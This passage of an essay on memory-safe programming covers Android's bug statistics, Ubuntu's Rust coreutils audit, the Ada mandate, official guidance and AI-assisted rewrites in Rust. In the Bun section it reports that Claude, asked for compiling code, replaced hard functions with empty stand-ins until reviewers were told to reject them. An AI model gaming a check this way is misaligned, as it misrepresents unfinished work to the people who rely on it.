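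CHERIoT, a version of CHERI for small devices, also uses capabilities to isolate parts of a program from one another. A memory bug in its networking code causes only that component to restart. The project acknowledges that the bug remains in the product until somebody fixes it, whereas Rust's compiler would often have forced a fix before release. It recommends using safe languages and CHERI together, so that the hardware can contain the unsafe code that the languages cannot avoid.

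Fil-C is a compiler for C and C++ that works with existing processors. It tracks which memory each pointer may use, adds a garbage collector, and stops the program at any invalid access. SoftBound and CETS did something similar by 2010, and Fil-C shares some of their problems. *Memory Safety Absolutists* (Sarnacki, 2026) reports that programs compiled with Fil-C may run a few times slower and cannot link to libraries built with ordinary compilers.

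Formal verification means proving mathematically that a particular program meets a specification. Watson and colleagues' examples include seL4, an operating system kernel, and CompCert, a C compiler. Such a proof can cover much more than memory safety, but it covers only the properties someone wrote down, and it depends on its assumptions being true.

In 2026 people also argued about whether Fil-C is safer than Rust. According to Sarnacki, Fil-C's author calls Rust memory-unsafe because programmers can write `unsafe`. Andrew Kelley, who created the language Zig, proposed a similar mode for Zig and described it as "actually memory safe (unlike Rust)". They have a point if the question is only which guarantee is stricter, because Fil-C checks the memory accesses that Rust leaves to the programmer in unsafe blocks, where one mistake can corrupt the program.

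Sarnacki replies that a strict guarantee does not help software that cannot adopt it. People often use Rust for programs that cannot tolerate a garbage collector or a large slowdown, and programs that could tolerate them would seldom need `unsafe` if written in Rust. He also points to Google's experience with Android, where memory bugs have been far rarer in Rust code than in C and C++. Fil-C turns each memory bug into a crash, but somebody still has to fix the bug, and attackers have occasionally found such crashes useful.

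Sarnacki's argument is stronger for new software. But much old C code will never be rewritten, and where such a program can acceptably run slower, Fil-C offers protection that Rust cannot.

### Logic errors in Ubuntu's Rust tools

An audit of new tools in Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, gives an unusually detailed picture of the bugs that remain in a memory-safe language. In 2025 Ubuntu's maker, Canonical, began to replace the GNU coreutils, a set of basic commands for tasks such as copying and deleting files, with uutils. The GNU tools are written in C and uutils is written in Rust. Canonical then hired the security firm Zellic to audit uutils. Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils* reports 113 issues across two rounds. Seven of the 73 issues from the first round were critical, according to a summary that Coopersmith (2026) passed on to a security mailing list in *Security audit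 of rust-coreutils*.

Canonical published 44 security advisories for uutils coreutils, a Rust version of the GNU tools, and none describes a memory bug. They describe logic errors and races, in which an attacker changes a file between two steps of a command. *uutils coreutils CVEs* (Funk, 2026) reproduces the descriptions in full. Funk works on the GNU tools and had no motive to flatter their Rust rival.

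Some of the mistakes were serious. The GNU tool gives an error message when someone types `kill -1` without a process number, but the Rust tool treated this as a command to terminate every process visible to it. The Rust `install` command deleted an old file and then created a new one under the same name. Between those steps, an attacker could use that name for a link to another file, such as the system's password file, and an administrator running `install` would overwrite that other file.

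The worst bug was in `chroot`, which confines a program to one directory. The Rust version entered the directory before looking up the user's name, so the lookup could load code that an attacker had placed there and run it with full administrative rights. This would give the attacker at least as much control as a successful buffer overflow.

Canonical kept the GNU versions of `cp`, `mv` and `rm` in its April 2026 release because of the race conditions. Rudra (2026) reported in *Ubuntu's Rustification Has a New Milestone! Coreutils Migration is Complete* that Canonical replaced these last three in version 26.10.

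Rust may even have made the races more likely. corrode's *Bugs Rust Won't Catch* observes that the most convenient file functions in Rust's standard library take a file's name and look it up again on each call, whereas C programmers more naturally keep using a file they have already opened. Other bugs came from the rewrite itself, because the GNU tools had accumulated decades of small corrections and people had written scripts that relied on their exact behavior.

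Still, corrode lists nine memory faults that GNU's developers fixed between 2021 and 2026, including a buffer overflow in `pwd`, which only prints the current directory's name. The audit found none in the Rust tools. Zellic may have missed some, as corrode acknowledges, but the difference is large for a similar period of development.

OpenNET's *Выпуск uutils 0.13, варианта GNU Coreutils на языке Rust. Уязвимость в uutils* (2026) describes four more vulnerabilities caused by logic errors, which came to light in November. One was rated 9.9 out of 10 for severity. The build process automatically copied translated messages into the source code, so a translator could write a message that closed its own quotation early, and the compiler would treat the rest as part of the program. An overflow attack can also turn an outsider's data into instructions, but here every pointer was valid, so Rust's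 memory-safety checks did not catch the flaw.

### Whether memory safety is a distraction

If a memory-safe program can still let an attacker take over the whole machine, perhaps memory safety gets too much attention. Klabnik, a member of the Rust community, makes a version of this objection in *Memory Safety is a Red Herring*. He thinks the important difference is between languages where undefined behaviour can arise anywhere and languages where it can arise only in marked places. Memory errors are the best-known source of undefined behaviour, but not the only one.

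Klabnik's example is a program that changes a list while looping over it. In C++ the outcome is undefined, so anything may happen. Java may raise an error. Ruby skips some items and carries on, which is wrong, but in a limited way. Rust does not compile the program. Klabnik uses the example to argue for a broader description of what safe languages do. He still sees reason to prioritize memory bugs, writing that if they make up 70% of vulnerabilities, focusing on them has a larger effect than focusing on anything else.

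Some programs would gain less than Windows or Chrome. CHERIoT notes that some C programs have never had a memory bug, because they use only fixed blocks of memory and do no arithmetic on pointers. Rewriting such programs in Rust would achieve little.

Where memory bugs are common, they are worth dealing with first, mainly because they can stop correct code elsewhere in the program from protecting it. A reader who knows what to look for can see a logic error like the one in `chroot` in the source code, but after a memory error, a program may do things that its source code does not describe. A reviewer of C code therefore cannot fully trust any security check without also trusting all the code that shares its memory. In safe Rust, the reviewer can examine the check by itself, and has more time for the kind of mistake that Zellic found.

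## Android's fall in memory bugs and the arithmetic behind it

In 2019, memory bugs made up 76% of the vulnerabilities in Android, Google's operating system for phones. Around that time, the Android team began writing more of its new code in memory-safe languages and left most of the existing C and C++ in place. By 2024 the share had fallen to 24%, according to Google. Vander Stoep (2025), who works on Android at Google, reported in *Rust in Android* that it dropped below 20% for the first time in 2025. At Microsoft, memory bugs had stayed near 70% of vulnerabilities for over a decade.

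A share can fall because other bugs become more common, so the yearly counts matter more. The Hacker News (2025) gives 223 memory vulnerabilities for 2019 and fewer than 50 for 2024. Google projected 36 for 2024, based on the 27 listed in its security bulletins by September. Together with the shares, these counts imply about 290 vulnerabilities of all kinds in 2019 and 150 in 2024. Vulnerabilities other than memory bugs rose from roughly 70 to 115, but that explains little of the fall in memory bugs' share. If they had stayed at 70, memory bugs would still have made up only a third of the total in 2024.

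The number of memory bugs fell overall but rose slightly in 2023, which Google attributes to an unusually large number of vulnerability reports that year.

Most of Android's code was still memory-unsafe in 2024. The number of memory bugs had fallen by more than four-fifths while most of the C and C++ remained, which could not have happened if bugs were spread evenly through the code. Google's explanation is that most vulnerabilities are in recently written or changed code.

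### Why old code has fewer bugs

A vulnerability leaves the code when somebody finds and fixes it. Suppose each one has the same chance of being found in any given year, however long it has been there. Then the number left in a batch of code shrinks by the same proportion every year:

density after t years = initial density × e^(−t/λ)

Density means vulnerabilities per million lines of code, e is about 2.718, and λ is the mean lifetime of a vulnerability, from when it enters the code until somebody finds and fixes it. With a mean lifetime of 2.5 years, about a third of the remaining vulnerabilities disappear each year. After five years the exponent is −5/2.5 = −2, and e^(−2) is 0.135, so five-year-old code has 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than when it was new. Google gives the 7.4 figure for the lifetimes it observed in Android and Chromium.

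Google also gives a more cautious figure of 3.4, which implies a mean lifetime of about 4.1 years. It comes from *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, in which Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) studied eleven open-source projects written mainly in C or C++, including Linux and Firefox. They linked 5,914 vulnerabilities to the changes that fixed them. To estimate when each vulnerability had entered the code, they took a weighted average of the dates when programmers had last edited the lines around the fix.

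This estimate can be wrong by years for a single vulnerability, but the errors mostly cancel out in an average. On 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origin was known, the method overestimated the mean lifetime by only 117 days. The mean across all the projects was 1,501 days, or 4.1 years, and project means ranged from 758 days in Chromium to 3,169 in tcpdump, a tool for inspecting network traffic. The exponential curve fitted well for lifetimes up to about 5,000 days, which covered 98% of the vulnerabilities. Within a project, memory bugs did not last significantly longer or shorter than other kinds, so the formula should apply to them too.

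Other researchers have found that code becomes safer with age. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues followed the operating system OpenBSD from 1998 to 2020 and Firefox from 2011 to 2020. Both became less vulnerable, although newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code.

Bugs in old code decline because people find and patch them, not because the code ages. This is the same work that seemed to achieve so little at Microsoft. Patching cleans up a fixed body of code, but it can't get ahead while programmers keep adding new bugs.

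### A worked example

A short equation can show both effects. Let N be the number of undiscovered memory bugs in a system and r the number that programmers add each year. If the mean lifetime is λ, people find and fix N/λ bugs a year, so the number of undiscovered bugs changes at the rate

dN/dt = r − N/λ

Suppose programmers add 100 bugs a year and each bug lasts 2.5 years on average. The number of undiscovered bugs then settles at 250, because at that level people remove 250/2.5 = 100 bugs a year, as many as programmers add. As long as programmers keep adding bugs at that rate, patching 100 a year won't make the software any safer.

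Now suppose the programmers gradually move to a memory-safe language, so that the number of new bugs falls in a straight line to zero over ten years. Nobody touches the old code except to fix bugs. In year t of the transition, programmers add bugs at a rate of 100 − 10t a year, and the solution of the equation is

bugs found per year = 125 − 10t − 25e^(−t/2.5)

| Year | New bugs per year | Undiscovered bugs | Bugs found per year |
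|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 250 | 100 |
| 5 | 50 | 179 | 72 |
| 10 | 0 | 61 | 25 |
| 15 | 0 | 8 | 3 |

The number of bugs found falls slowly at first. In year five, programmers add half as many bugs as before, but people find only 28% fewer, because many of the bugs they find date from earlier years. With the longer mean lifetime of 4.1 years, the decline is slower, and people still find 79 bugs in year five and 37 in year ten. After that, the old bugs run out quickly. Yet the amount of C and C++ code in this example grows until year ten and never shrinks.

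Google's own simulation assumes that the code base doubles in size every six years (about 12% growth a year), that vulnerabilities last 2.5 years on average, and that new code takes ten years to move to memory-safe languages. The move follows an S-shaped curve, slow at the beginning and end and fast in the middle. Because the code base grows this quickly, programmers in the simulation still write a lot of memory-unsafe code in the early years. By the final year, the code base contains more memory-unsafe code than at the start but significantly fewer memory vulnerabilities.

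Android's actual count of memory bugs fell faster than the worked example allows. If its developers had added no memory bugs after 2019 and existing bugs had lasted 2.5 years on average, the yearly count would have fallen from 223 to about 30 by 2024. The projected count for 2024 was 36, even though the developers were still writing C++. According to Vander Stoep, they added far more C++ than Rust from 2020 to 2022, and about equal amounts in 2024.

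So the change of language probably can't explain the whole fall. Google also noticed that Android did better than the simulation, and suggests that its efforts to make the remaining C and C++ safer may have helped. TechRadar's *Google says Rust is the key to cutting Android vulnerabilities* mentions some of these efforts, including a hardened memory allocator and more fuzzing. Fuzzing that catches bugs before release would let fewer new ones reach users, even if programmers made as many mistakes as before. The team may also have used Rust first where Android's memory bugs were most common.

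### Rust and C++ compared in 2025

By 2025 Android contained about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory vulnerability, or 0.2 per million lines. Vander Stoep puts the historical figure for Android's C and C++ at around 1,000 per million lines. He calls this a more than thousandfold reduction, though the figures give a factor of 5,000.

The single vulnerability, CVE-2025-48530, was a buffer overflow in unsafe code in CrabbyAVIF, a Rust library for reading AVIF images. Google fixed it before any public release and gave it a CVE number mainly to ensure the patch got priority.

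Attackers could not have exploited the bug on a phone that used Scudo, Android's default memory allocator. Scudo surrounds large blocks of memory with guard pages, which the program may not touch. An overflow past the end of a block hits a guard page and crashes the program before it can corrupt anything else. The crash also helped Google's engineers notice the bug, though they lost time because the crash report did not make clear that an overflow was the cause. Guard pages are a kind of mitigation developed for C, but here they protected users from a mistake in Rust. Scudo is optional, however, and Google was still trying to persuade phone makers to require it.

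The productivity figures surprised Google more than the security ones. Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25% less time in code review. Developers rolled back (withdrew after adding to the code) medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of those sizes. If these figures are right, the extra work of satisfying Rust's compiler saves at least as much work later in the process.

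To make the comparison fairer, Vander Stoep included only changes by Android's own developers, many of whom write both languages, and grouped the changes by size. But he could not assign the work at random. A new component in Rust may be easier to change safely than an old one in C++ that many other parts of the system depend on, and this would make Rust look better than it is.

All these figures come from Google, which has committed to Rust and gave the Rust Foundation $1 million. Outsiders can count the vulnerabilities in Android's public bulletins, but they can't check Google's figures for review times and rollbacks.

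One bug is also very little evidence for a rate. By the usual statistical standard, it is compatible with an expected number as high as 5.6, or 1.1 per million lines. The Rust code is younger too, so people have had less time to find its bugs. If all of it were a year old and bugs lasted 4.1 years on average, people would have found 22% of them. Correcting for both problems raises the estimate to about 5 per million lines, still 200 times lower than the figure for C and C++.

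It remains unclear whether the 1,000 and the 0.2 count the same thing. Vander Stoep does not explain how Google got the 1,000, and people may search Rust code less thoroughly because they expect to find little. The exact ratio is therefore unreliable, but only a very large error would remove the difference altogether.

The same numbers help address a common worry about unsafe code. About 4% of Android's Rust, some 200,000 lines, is inside `unsafe` blocks. At the rate for C and C++, those lines would have contained about 200 memory vulnerabilities, but Google found one. Vander Stoep is not certain why, but he suggests that reviewers examine unsafe blocks more closely and that most of Rust's checks still apply inside them.

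### AI bug finding in old code

The decay formula assumes that old code has few bugs left. But in April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Mythos Preview had found thousands of software vulnerabilities, including previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). Major operating systems and browsers are among the most heavily examined programs.

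In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence. It counted 142% more high-severity and critical vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. Some of the bugs Mythos Preview found had survived for many years in thoroughly tested software. Epoch AI was less sure that the model was responsible for the increase, because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models to find flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same bugs with the same funding.

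A surge like this can be consistent with the formula, because AI may be finding the same bugs sooner, which would shorten their mean lifetime. In the worked example, before the change of language, there were 250 undiscovered bugs and people found 100 a year. If AI halved the mean lifetime to 1.25 years, the number found would jump at once to 200 a year, even with no extra bugs in the code. It would then fall back towards 100 a year as the number of undiscovered bugs fell to 125.

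The formula would have a bigger problem if AI were finding bugs that people would otherwise never have found. Alexopoulos and colleagues could measure lifetimes only for vulnerabilities that somebody had discovered, so their average leaves out bugs that no existing method can find. Suppose new code has 100 bugs per million lines, and existing methods can't find 10 of them. After five years, ordinary searching will have reduced the other 90 to 12, leaving 22 bugs per million lines. The density will have fallen by a factor of 4.5 instead of 7.4, and the 10 hidden bugs will remain until somebody has a better tool.

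Fuzzing offers some evidence that such bugs exist. It became common in open-source projects around 2016, and Alexopoulos and colleagues expected it to turn up many old memory bugs in Linux at first and then to shorten bug lifetimes, but they saw no such effect. Four of the five longest-lived vulnerabilities whose origins they knew were memory-related bugs in Linux, each about 13 years old. In Linux's USB code, fuzzing uncovered a batch of vulnerabilities in 2017 and another in 2019, and a later tool found more.

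Alexopoulos and colleagues also considered the objection that old code only looks safe because nobody examines it. They doubted this because they did not think people search old code very differently from even older code. That was a reasonable judgement in 2022, when expert attention was scarce. AI makes it much easier to search everything, so the objection is worth reconsidering.

Some evidence also suggests that AI can exhaust the supply of old bugs. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had reportedly run several AI scanners on their code before they tried Mythos Preview. Epoch AI reports that the model then found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl is one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, so most software probably has more old bugs left to find.

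Linux's developers hope they are seeing the same thing at an earlier stage. In a discussion of Ptacek's *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026) on the news site LWN, the contributor wtarreau said that reports to the Linux kernel's security list had risen from two or three a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day in early 2026. The first wave of AI-written reports had been mostly worthless, but most of the new ones were correct, and the list had to bring in more maintainers to handle them. He suspected that people were now reporting bugs faster than programmers wrote them, and might be "purging a long backlog".

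The best test would be to compare the ages of the bugs AI finds with those of bugs found earlier. If the mix of ages is similar, AI is only speeding up the decay. If old bugs are much more common among the new finds, the earlier estimates overstated how safe old code is. Epoch AI gives striking examples of old bugs, but examples can't show how common such bugs are.

We can't answer the question from Android's own bulletins either. Google fixed 180 vulnerabilities in September 2026 and 25 in October, according to the Japanese news report *2026年10月のAndroidセキュリティ情報が公開* (窓の杜, 2026). It then fixed 216 in November and 85 in December. The four-month total of 506 is far more than the roughly 290 that Google's figures imply for all of 2019.

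These monthly totals don't show that the fall in memory bugs has reversed, because they include every kind of vulnerability and cover more software than Google's memory-bug figures do. Jornal 24 Horas' *Google corrige 216 falhas de segurança no Android em atualização* (2026) reported that 97 of the 216 fixes in November were in the kernel and in components from chip makers such as Qualcomm. Another 65 were in Android's Framework, which is largely written in Java and so is an unlikely place for memory bugs. Memory bugs do still occur. RodHat's *Android 17 QPR2* (2026) lists a December fix for one that let a video decoder write outside its memory, which an attacker could have used to run code on the phone remotely.

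None of this weakens the case for writing new code in memory-safe languages. If AI finds bugs faster, a company that keeps adding them will have more to patch, and attackers can use similar tools. The case for leaving old code alone is weaker, because it depends on old code having few bugs left. Companies with a lot of old C and C++ now have good reason to search it with AI before attackers do, or to have AI translate the most exposed parts into a memory-safe language.

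## The government and industry push, and how long the change takes

Google changed Android's languages voluntarily, but governments have also tried to get programmers to use safer languages. In 1983, decades before Rust, the US Department of Defense required its most important new software to be written in a language called Ada. It dropped the requirement in 1997.

### The Ada mandate

The department created Ada mainly to save money. The National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997) reports a widely cited estimate that the department's programmers and contractors were using at least 450 languages and dialects in the 1970s. Nobody could afford to build good tools for so many languages, and often only the original contractor could maintain a system.

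Protection from memory bugs was a side benefit of Ada. The language checks array indexes while a program runs, so it would have caught the faulty loop that wrote to element 100. It doesn't need a garbage collector, which made it suitable for weapons and other systems with strict timing. But it lets programmers release memory by hand, so use-after-free bugs can still occur.

The 1983 policy covered new mission-critical software, such as that in weapons and command systems. Contractors often chose other languages anyway, partly because Ada's tools were not ready. In 1987 the department therefore extended the requirement to most of the software it bought or wrote. Existing systems could keep their language until an upgrade redesigned or added more than a third of the code, and commercial products were exempt.

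Any other project that wanted to avoid Ada needed a waiver. It had to show an assistant secretary or an equally senior official that another language from an approved list would cost less over the software's life. The services granted 31 waivers between 1992 and the review. Yet in 1994 Ada made up a third of the mission-critical code in conventional programming languages, while C, which was never on the approved list, made up 22%. Since officials approved most requests, the National Research Council's committee concluded that many projects had used other languages without requesting a waiver. Some managers used Ada where it was a poor choice because they feared that a request would make them look bad.

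Ada had practical problems that the mandate couldn't solve. The first compilers were slow, unreliable and expensive, and good ones took several years to appear. Commercial software usually came with an interface for C programs, and an Ada version might follow months or years later. Only 6 of the 53 leading American computer science programmes taught the language. In the job advertisements the committee checked in two newspapers, Ada made up less than 3% of the references to languages and tools, while C and C++ each made up more than 23%. A programmer could reasonably worry that learning Ada would limit their career.

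The committee wanted to keep the Ada requirement for warfighting software and drop it elsewhere. According to the National Research Council's summary, it also told the department to either spend about $15 million a year on Ada's tools and users or end the requirement. The department was planning to cut its support from $10 million a year to almost nothing. The committee included people from two companies that sold Ada products, but it acknowledged that its evidence was too incomplete to show how much the choice of language affected a project.

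Emmett Paige, the assistant secretary responsible, changed the policy in a memo of 29 April 1997. Projects no longer needed a waiver to use a language other than Ada, as Kempe (1997) reported in *Ada Waivers No Longer Required by US DoD*. Hamilton and Pape (2017), in *Ada*, recall well-founded rumours as early as May 1996 that the department wanted to stop paying for Ada. Hamilton ran the department's Ada office when the mandate ended. Some suppliers welcomed the change. Keller, writing in the trade press, quoted a marketing executive at Rational, which sold Ada tools, who thought the language might benefit because many engineers disliked it for being compulsory.

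The mandate left the department with about 50 million lines of Ada in its weapons and command systems, where Ada was the most common language. But the department required Ada before good compilers existed, and withdrew its funding around the time Ada's compilers had caught up with those for other languages. It also bought too small a share of the world's software to get commercial developers to adopt Ada.

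### Official guidance since 2022

The current push relies on advice. In November 2022 the US National Security Agency (NSA) recommended that organisations move from C and C++ to memory-safe languages where possible, and use mitigations to protect the code they could not move. In a joint paper a year later, CISA, the NSA, the FBI and agencies from four allied countries asked software makers to publish roadmaps. Each company was to say when it would start writing new systems in memory-safe languages, how it would train its developers and which old code it would deal with first. The agencies acknowledged that the change might mean more work at the start (quoted in Wallach, 2026, *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*).

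In a February 2024 report, the White House cyber director's office presented memory-safe languages as the most efficient way to prevent memory bugs. For systems that could not easily use these languages, such as some spacecraft software, it recommended safer hardware and formal verification.

CISA's *Product Security Bad Practices* (October 2024), written with the FBI, is the only one of these documents with a deadline. It addresses companies whose products support critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, and calls starting a new product line in C or C++ "dangerous" when a memory-safe language is readily available. For existing products, it asks companies to publish a memory-safety roadmap by 1 January 2026, or "by the end of 2025" in the revised version. The roadmap should prioritize exposed code, such as code that handles network traffic or encryption, and companies should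 be able to show that it will substantially reduce memory bugs. Products whose support ends before 2030 don't need one.

In June 2025 the NSA and CISA published another guide to memory-safe languages. They recommended that companies adopt the languages gradually, beginning with new code and the riskiest components, and make sure the new code works with the old.

None of this guidance is binding. The list of bad practices states that it "imposes no requirement", so a company without a roadmap on 1 January 2026 broke no rule. Later that month, the White House budget office withdrew a rule requiring federal agencies to collect standard statements about secure development from their software suppliers, and let each agency decide what to ask for. The old rule did not require memory-safe languages, but it gave the government a way to put pressure on suppliers.

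The guidance probably contributed little to the best results so far. Android's developers began moving to memory-safe languages about three years before the NSA's first recommendation, and the number of memory bugs was already falling. Official advice may matter more to companies without a security team the size of Google's, since it gives their engineers an argument to use with managers and customers.

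### Commitments by Microsoft, Linux, Chromium and Meta

Microsoft's security engineers proposed safer languages in 2019, but the company has moved slowly. In September 2022 Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of its cloud business, said programmers should stop starting new projects in C and C++. By 2023 Microsoft had put some Rust into the Windows kernel. In December 2025 Galen Hunt, a senior Microsoft engineer, wrote that he aimed to use AI to eliminate all of the company's C and C++ by 2030. He soon clarified that this was a research project and that Microsoft was not rewriting Windows in Rust.

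Linux's developers accepted support for Rust as an experiment in December 2022. Some objected strongly because changes to the C code could now break Rust code they did not know how to fix. Three years later, the leading maintainers agreed that the experiment was over and Rust would stay, though most of the kernel was still in C. *Rewriting in Rust* (Maćkowski and Grzelak, 2026) describes Rust's adoption in Linux and Windows as arguably the greatest validation the language has received.

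Chromium's developers announced in January 2023 that they would allow Rust libraries in the browser. They have since used Rust for several components that read fonts and other files from the web. These components are a sensible place to begin because they handle untrusted data and have fairly narrow connections to the rest of the browser.

Other parts of a browser, such as the JavaScript engine, are harder to protect. Even an engine written in Rust generates machine instructions that Rust's compiler never checks, and a mistake in them can corrupt memory. *Memory Safety at Scale* (Rebert, 2026) gives Google's V8 engine as an example of software that a rewrite would not make fully safe.

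Rust's fastest recent growth has coincided with the use of AI. Matsakis (2026), in *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)*, quotes the programmer David Tolnay as saying that Meta's engineers had already written twice as much Rust in 2026 as in the previous nine years combined. Matsakis, who has long worked on Rust's design, thinks one reason is that the compiler catches many of the mistakes AI coding agents make. The Meta figure doesn't show that the amount of unsafe code fell, because we don't know how much of the new Rust replaced C++ and how much would otherwise have been written in Java or Python, which are already memory-safe.

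### The C++ community's reply

Soon after the NSA published its advice, Bjarne Stroustrup, who created C++, objected that it treated C and C++ as one language and ignored decades of improvements. Modern C++ has containers that track their own size and pointers that release memory automatically, and a careful programmer can avoid most of the old mistakes. But the compiler does not enforce any of this, and Microsoft's and Google's bug counts come from teams with strong incentives to be careful.

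Stroustrup's answer to that problem is profiles, sets of rules that a compiler would enforce in the parts of a program that developers choose. In 2024, the compiler writer Sean Baxter proposed a stricter approach called Safe C++, which would have added borrowing rules like Rust's and a new standard library. The C++ standards committee preferred profiles, mainly because they were expected to work with existing code, but did not finish them in time for the 2026 standard.

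The 2026 C++ standard includes an option for bounds checks in the standard library. Google turned on similar checks across its server software and reported in 2024 that they slowed it by 0.3% on average, far less than the 67% that Szekeres and colleagues listed for checks on every pointer. The library checks cover only the library's containers, so they miss errors with ordinary pointers and most use-after-free bugs. They are still an easy improvement for companies that cannot leave C++.

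### The transition in five stages

Android has gone furthest among the large systems, so it gives the most complete set of dates.

| Stage | Year | Event | Years since previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe language known | 1963 | Elliott delivers an ALGOL that checks array bounds | – |
| Usable substitute for C | 2015 | Rust's developers release its first stable version | 52 |
| First large commitment | 2019 | Android's developers begin moving new code to safe languages | 4 |
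| Most new code is safe | 2022 | Android 13 | 3 |
| Memory bugs down by more than three-quarters | 2024 | Android has fewer than 50, compared with 223 in 2019 | 2 |

The whole change took 61 years, including 52 before C programmers had a substitute with comparable control and speed. The last two stages overlapped, because memory bugs began to fall before most new code was memory-safe.

The 52-year figure depends on what counts as a substitute. Java gave programmers too little control to qualify, but Ada arguably did qualify. It offered bounds checks and close control of the hardware from the 1980s, so programmers had a reasonable alternative, at least for buffer overflows, some thirty years before Rust. They were slow to use it because compilers were expensive, interfaces were missing and few programmers knew Ada. The long wait therefore included time to develop tools and train people, as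 well as time to invent a suitable language.

Rust had several advantages that early Ada lacked. Its compiler was free from the start, Rust programs can call C libraries efficiently, and programmers liked the language before any government recommended it. Wallach notes that Rust's growing popularity makes it easier to hire and train people.

Nine years is also close to the best case, because Google controls most of Android's code, employs many of its developers and could decide that new components should be in safe languages. "Most new code" in Android 13 includes Java and Kotlin, a newer language that works with Java. Rust alone did not catch up with C++ until 2024. Linux depends on thousands of contributors from different companies. Its developers took seven years after Rust's release to accept it and another three to make it permanent, and they still write mostly C.

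These dates are for the change in new code. Android's old C and C++ code stayed in place because rewriting it by hand would have cost too much. AI may lower that cost.

### Google's rewrite of giflib

The giflib library reads GIF images and has about 3,000 lines of C. Many programs use it, often on images from strangers. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes how the company used AI to help rewrite the library in Rust.

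Google's engineers gave the C code to the AI model Gemini and asked it to translate the code into Rust. They kept the original interface so existing C programs could use the new library without changes. According to 何 (2026), in *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞*, Gemini did much of the work, but people had to correct its handling of ownership and lifetimes, especially where C and Rust code exchange pointers. The Rust compiler can't check what C code does with a pointer.

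The engineers checked whether the two versions were equivalent with differential testing, which runs both on the same input and compares the results. They decoded more than 30 million real GIF files and checked that the images matched exactly. Then they fuzzed the library for six days with 200 million generated inputs.

The fuzzing revealed two bugs in the original C code. The code mishandled an unusual case when decompressing images, and it could write outside its memory, a bug that an earlier patched version had introduced. Outside researchers later reported the second bug, now catalogued as CVE-2026-26740. Google had already replaced the C library in its own systems, so the bug didn't affect them.

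The Rust version ran about as fast as the C version. It also let Google remove the sandbox, a restricted environment where it had run the image decoder to contain any attack. Removing the sandbox shortened the longest delays. Dropping a mitigation like this recovers some of the speed lost to it, but it also makes security depend more on the remaining unsafe code at the library's boundary, where the engineers had to correct Gemini.

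### Bun's port from Zig to Rust

A person can read a library of 3,000 lines in full. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, was far larger, with 535,496 lines in Zig, a language that leaves memory management to the programmer much as C does. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator ported it in 11 days in May 2026, using a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

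Bun's developers ran AddressSanitizer on every change, fuzzed the program around the clock and tested for memory leaks, but bugs such as use-after-free kept appearing. Sumner wrote that they "could have kept fixing these kinds of bugs one-off in perpetuity". He had considered a strict style guide, but reviewers would have had to enforce it, whereas Rust's compiler would reject many of the mistakes automatically.

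He first spent about three hours working with Claude on a guide for turning Zig patterns into Rust. Claude then studied every data structure to work out how long each pointer had to remain valid, since Rust requires this information and Zig does not record it. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude translated the remaining 1,445. For each file, one copy wrote the Rust, two others looked for mistakes, and another fixed them. The reviewers saw the new code but not the first copy's reasoning, so they would not simply accept its explanation.

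None of the first version worked. At one point the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced some of the difficult functions with empty stand-ins, so he changed the instructions to make reviewers reject such workarounds. He spent most of the 11 days watching the process and correcting it through changes like this, and rarely edited the code by hand.

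The main check that the Rust version behaved like the original was Bun's test suite, which contains about a million assertions (statements about what the program should do). The tests were written in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so they could run against the Rust version without being translated. In the first full run, 972 test files failed. Two days later 23 were still failing, and by 14 May the tests passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor that Bun supports.

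Passing tests did not make the new code memory-safe. Sumner chose to keep the Rust close to the original Zig and reduce the unsafe code later. One mistake the AI reviewers caught was a use-after-free. The Rust code called a C library to close a connection, then released the connection's memory while the library was still using it. The Rust compiler had accepted this because it couldn't detect that the library had kept a pointer. About a fifth of Bun's own code was in C++, and Bun still depends on large C and C++ libraries, including its JavaScript engine.

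After the port, the developers ran 11 rounds of AI security review and expanded their fuzzing, according to *Rewriting Bun in Rust*. In July, Willison (2026) reported a test that found the new version's number inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which suggests that Anthropic was confident in the result. People will need to use the port for longer before it becomes clearer whether it has reduced memory bugs.

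Gergely reports in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that the AI work cost $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimated that without AI, three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, during which they could not have improved anything else, and he said they would never have done it.

That is about 31 cents a line. The industry estimate that Wallach quotes, $1 trillion for a billion lines, is $1,000 a line, more than 3,000 times as much. The comparison understates the cost of using AI, because the 31 cents leaves out Sumner's time, the years of work behind the test suite and the remaining cleanup. But even if the true cost were a hundred times higher, it would be about $31 a line. Many companies that could not consider a rewrite before could afford one at that price.

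Gergely stresses that Bun had an engineer who knew the code very well and a test suite good enough to trust. Old C programs often have neither.

### TRACTOR and the problem of equivalence

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is working on those harder cases. According to DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust*, its TRACTOR programme aims to translate C into Rust as good as a skilled Rust programmer would write. Six teams began work in June 2025, using different mixtures of AI and conventional program analysis, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluates the results. Wallach, who manages the programme, said in 2026 that it was too early to name winners. The first tests had used small C programs written for the purpose.

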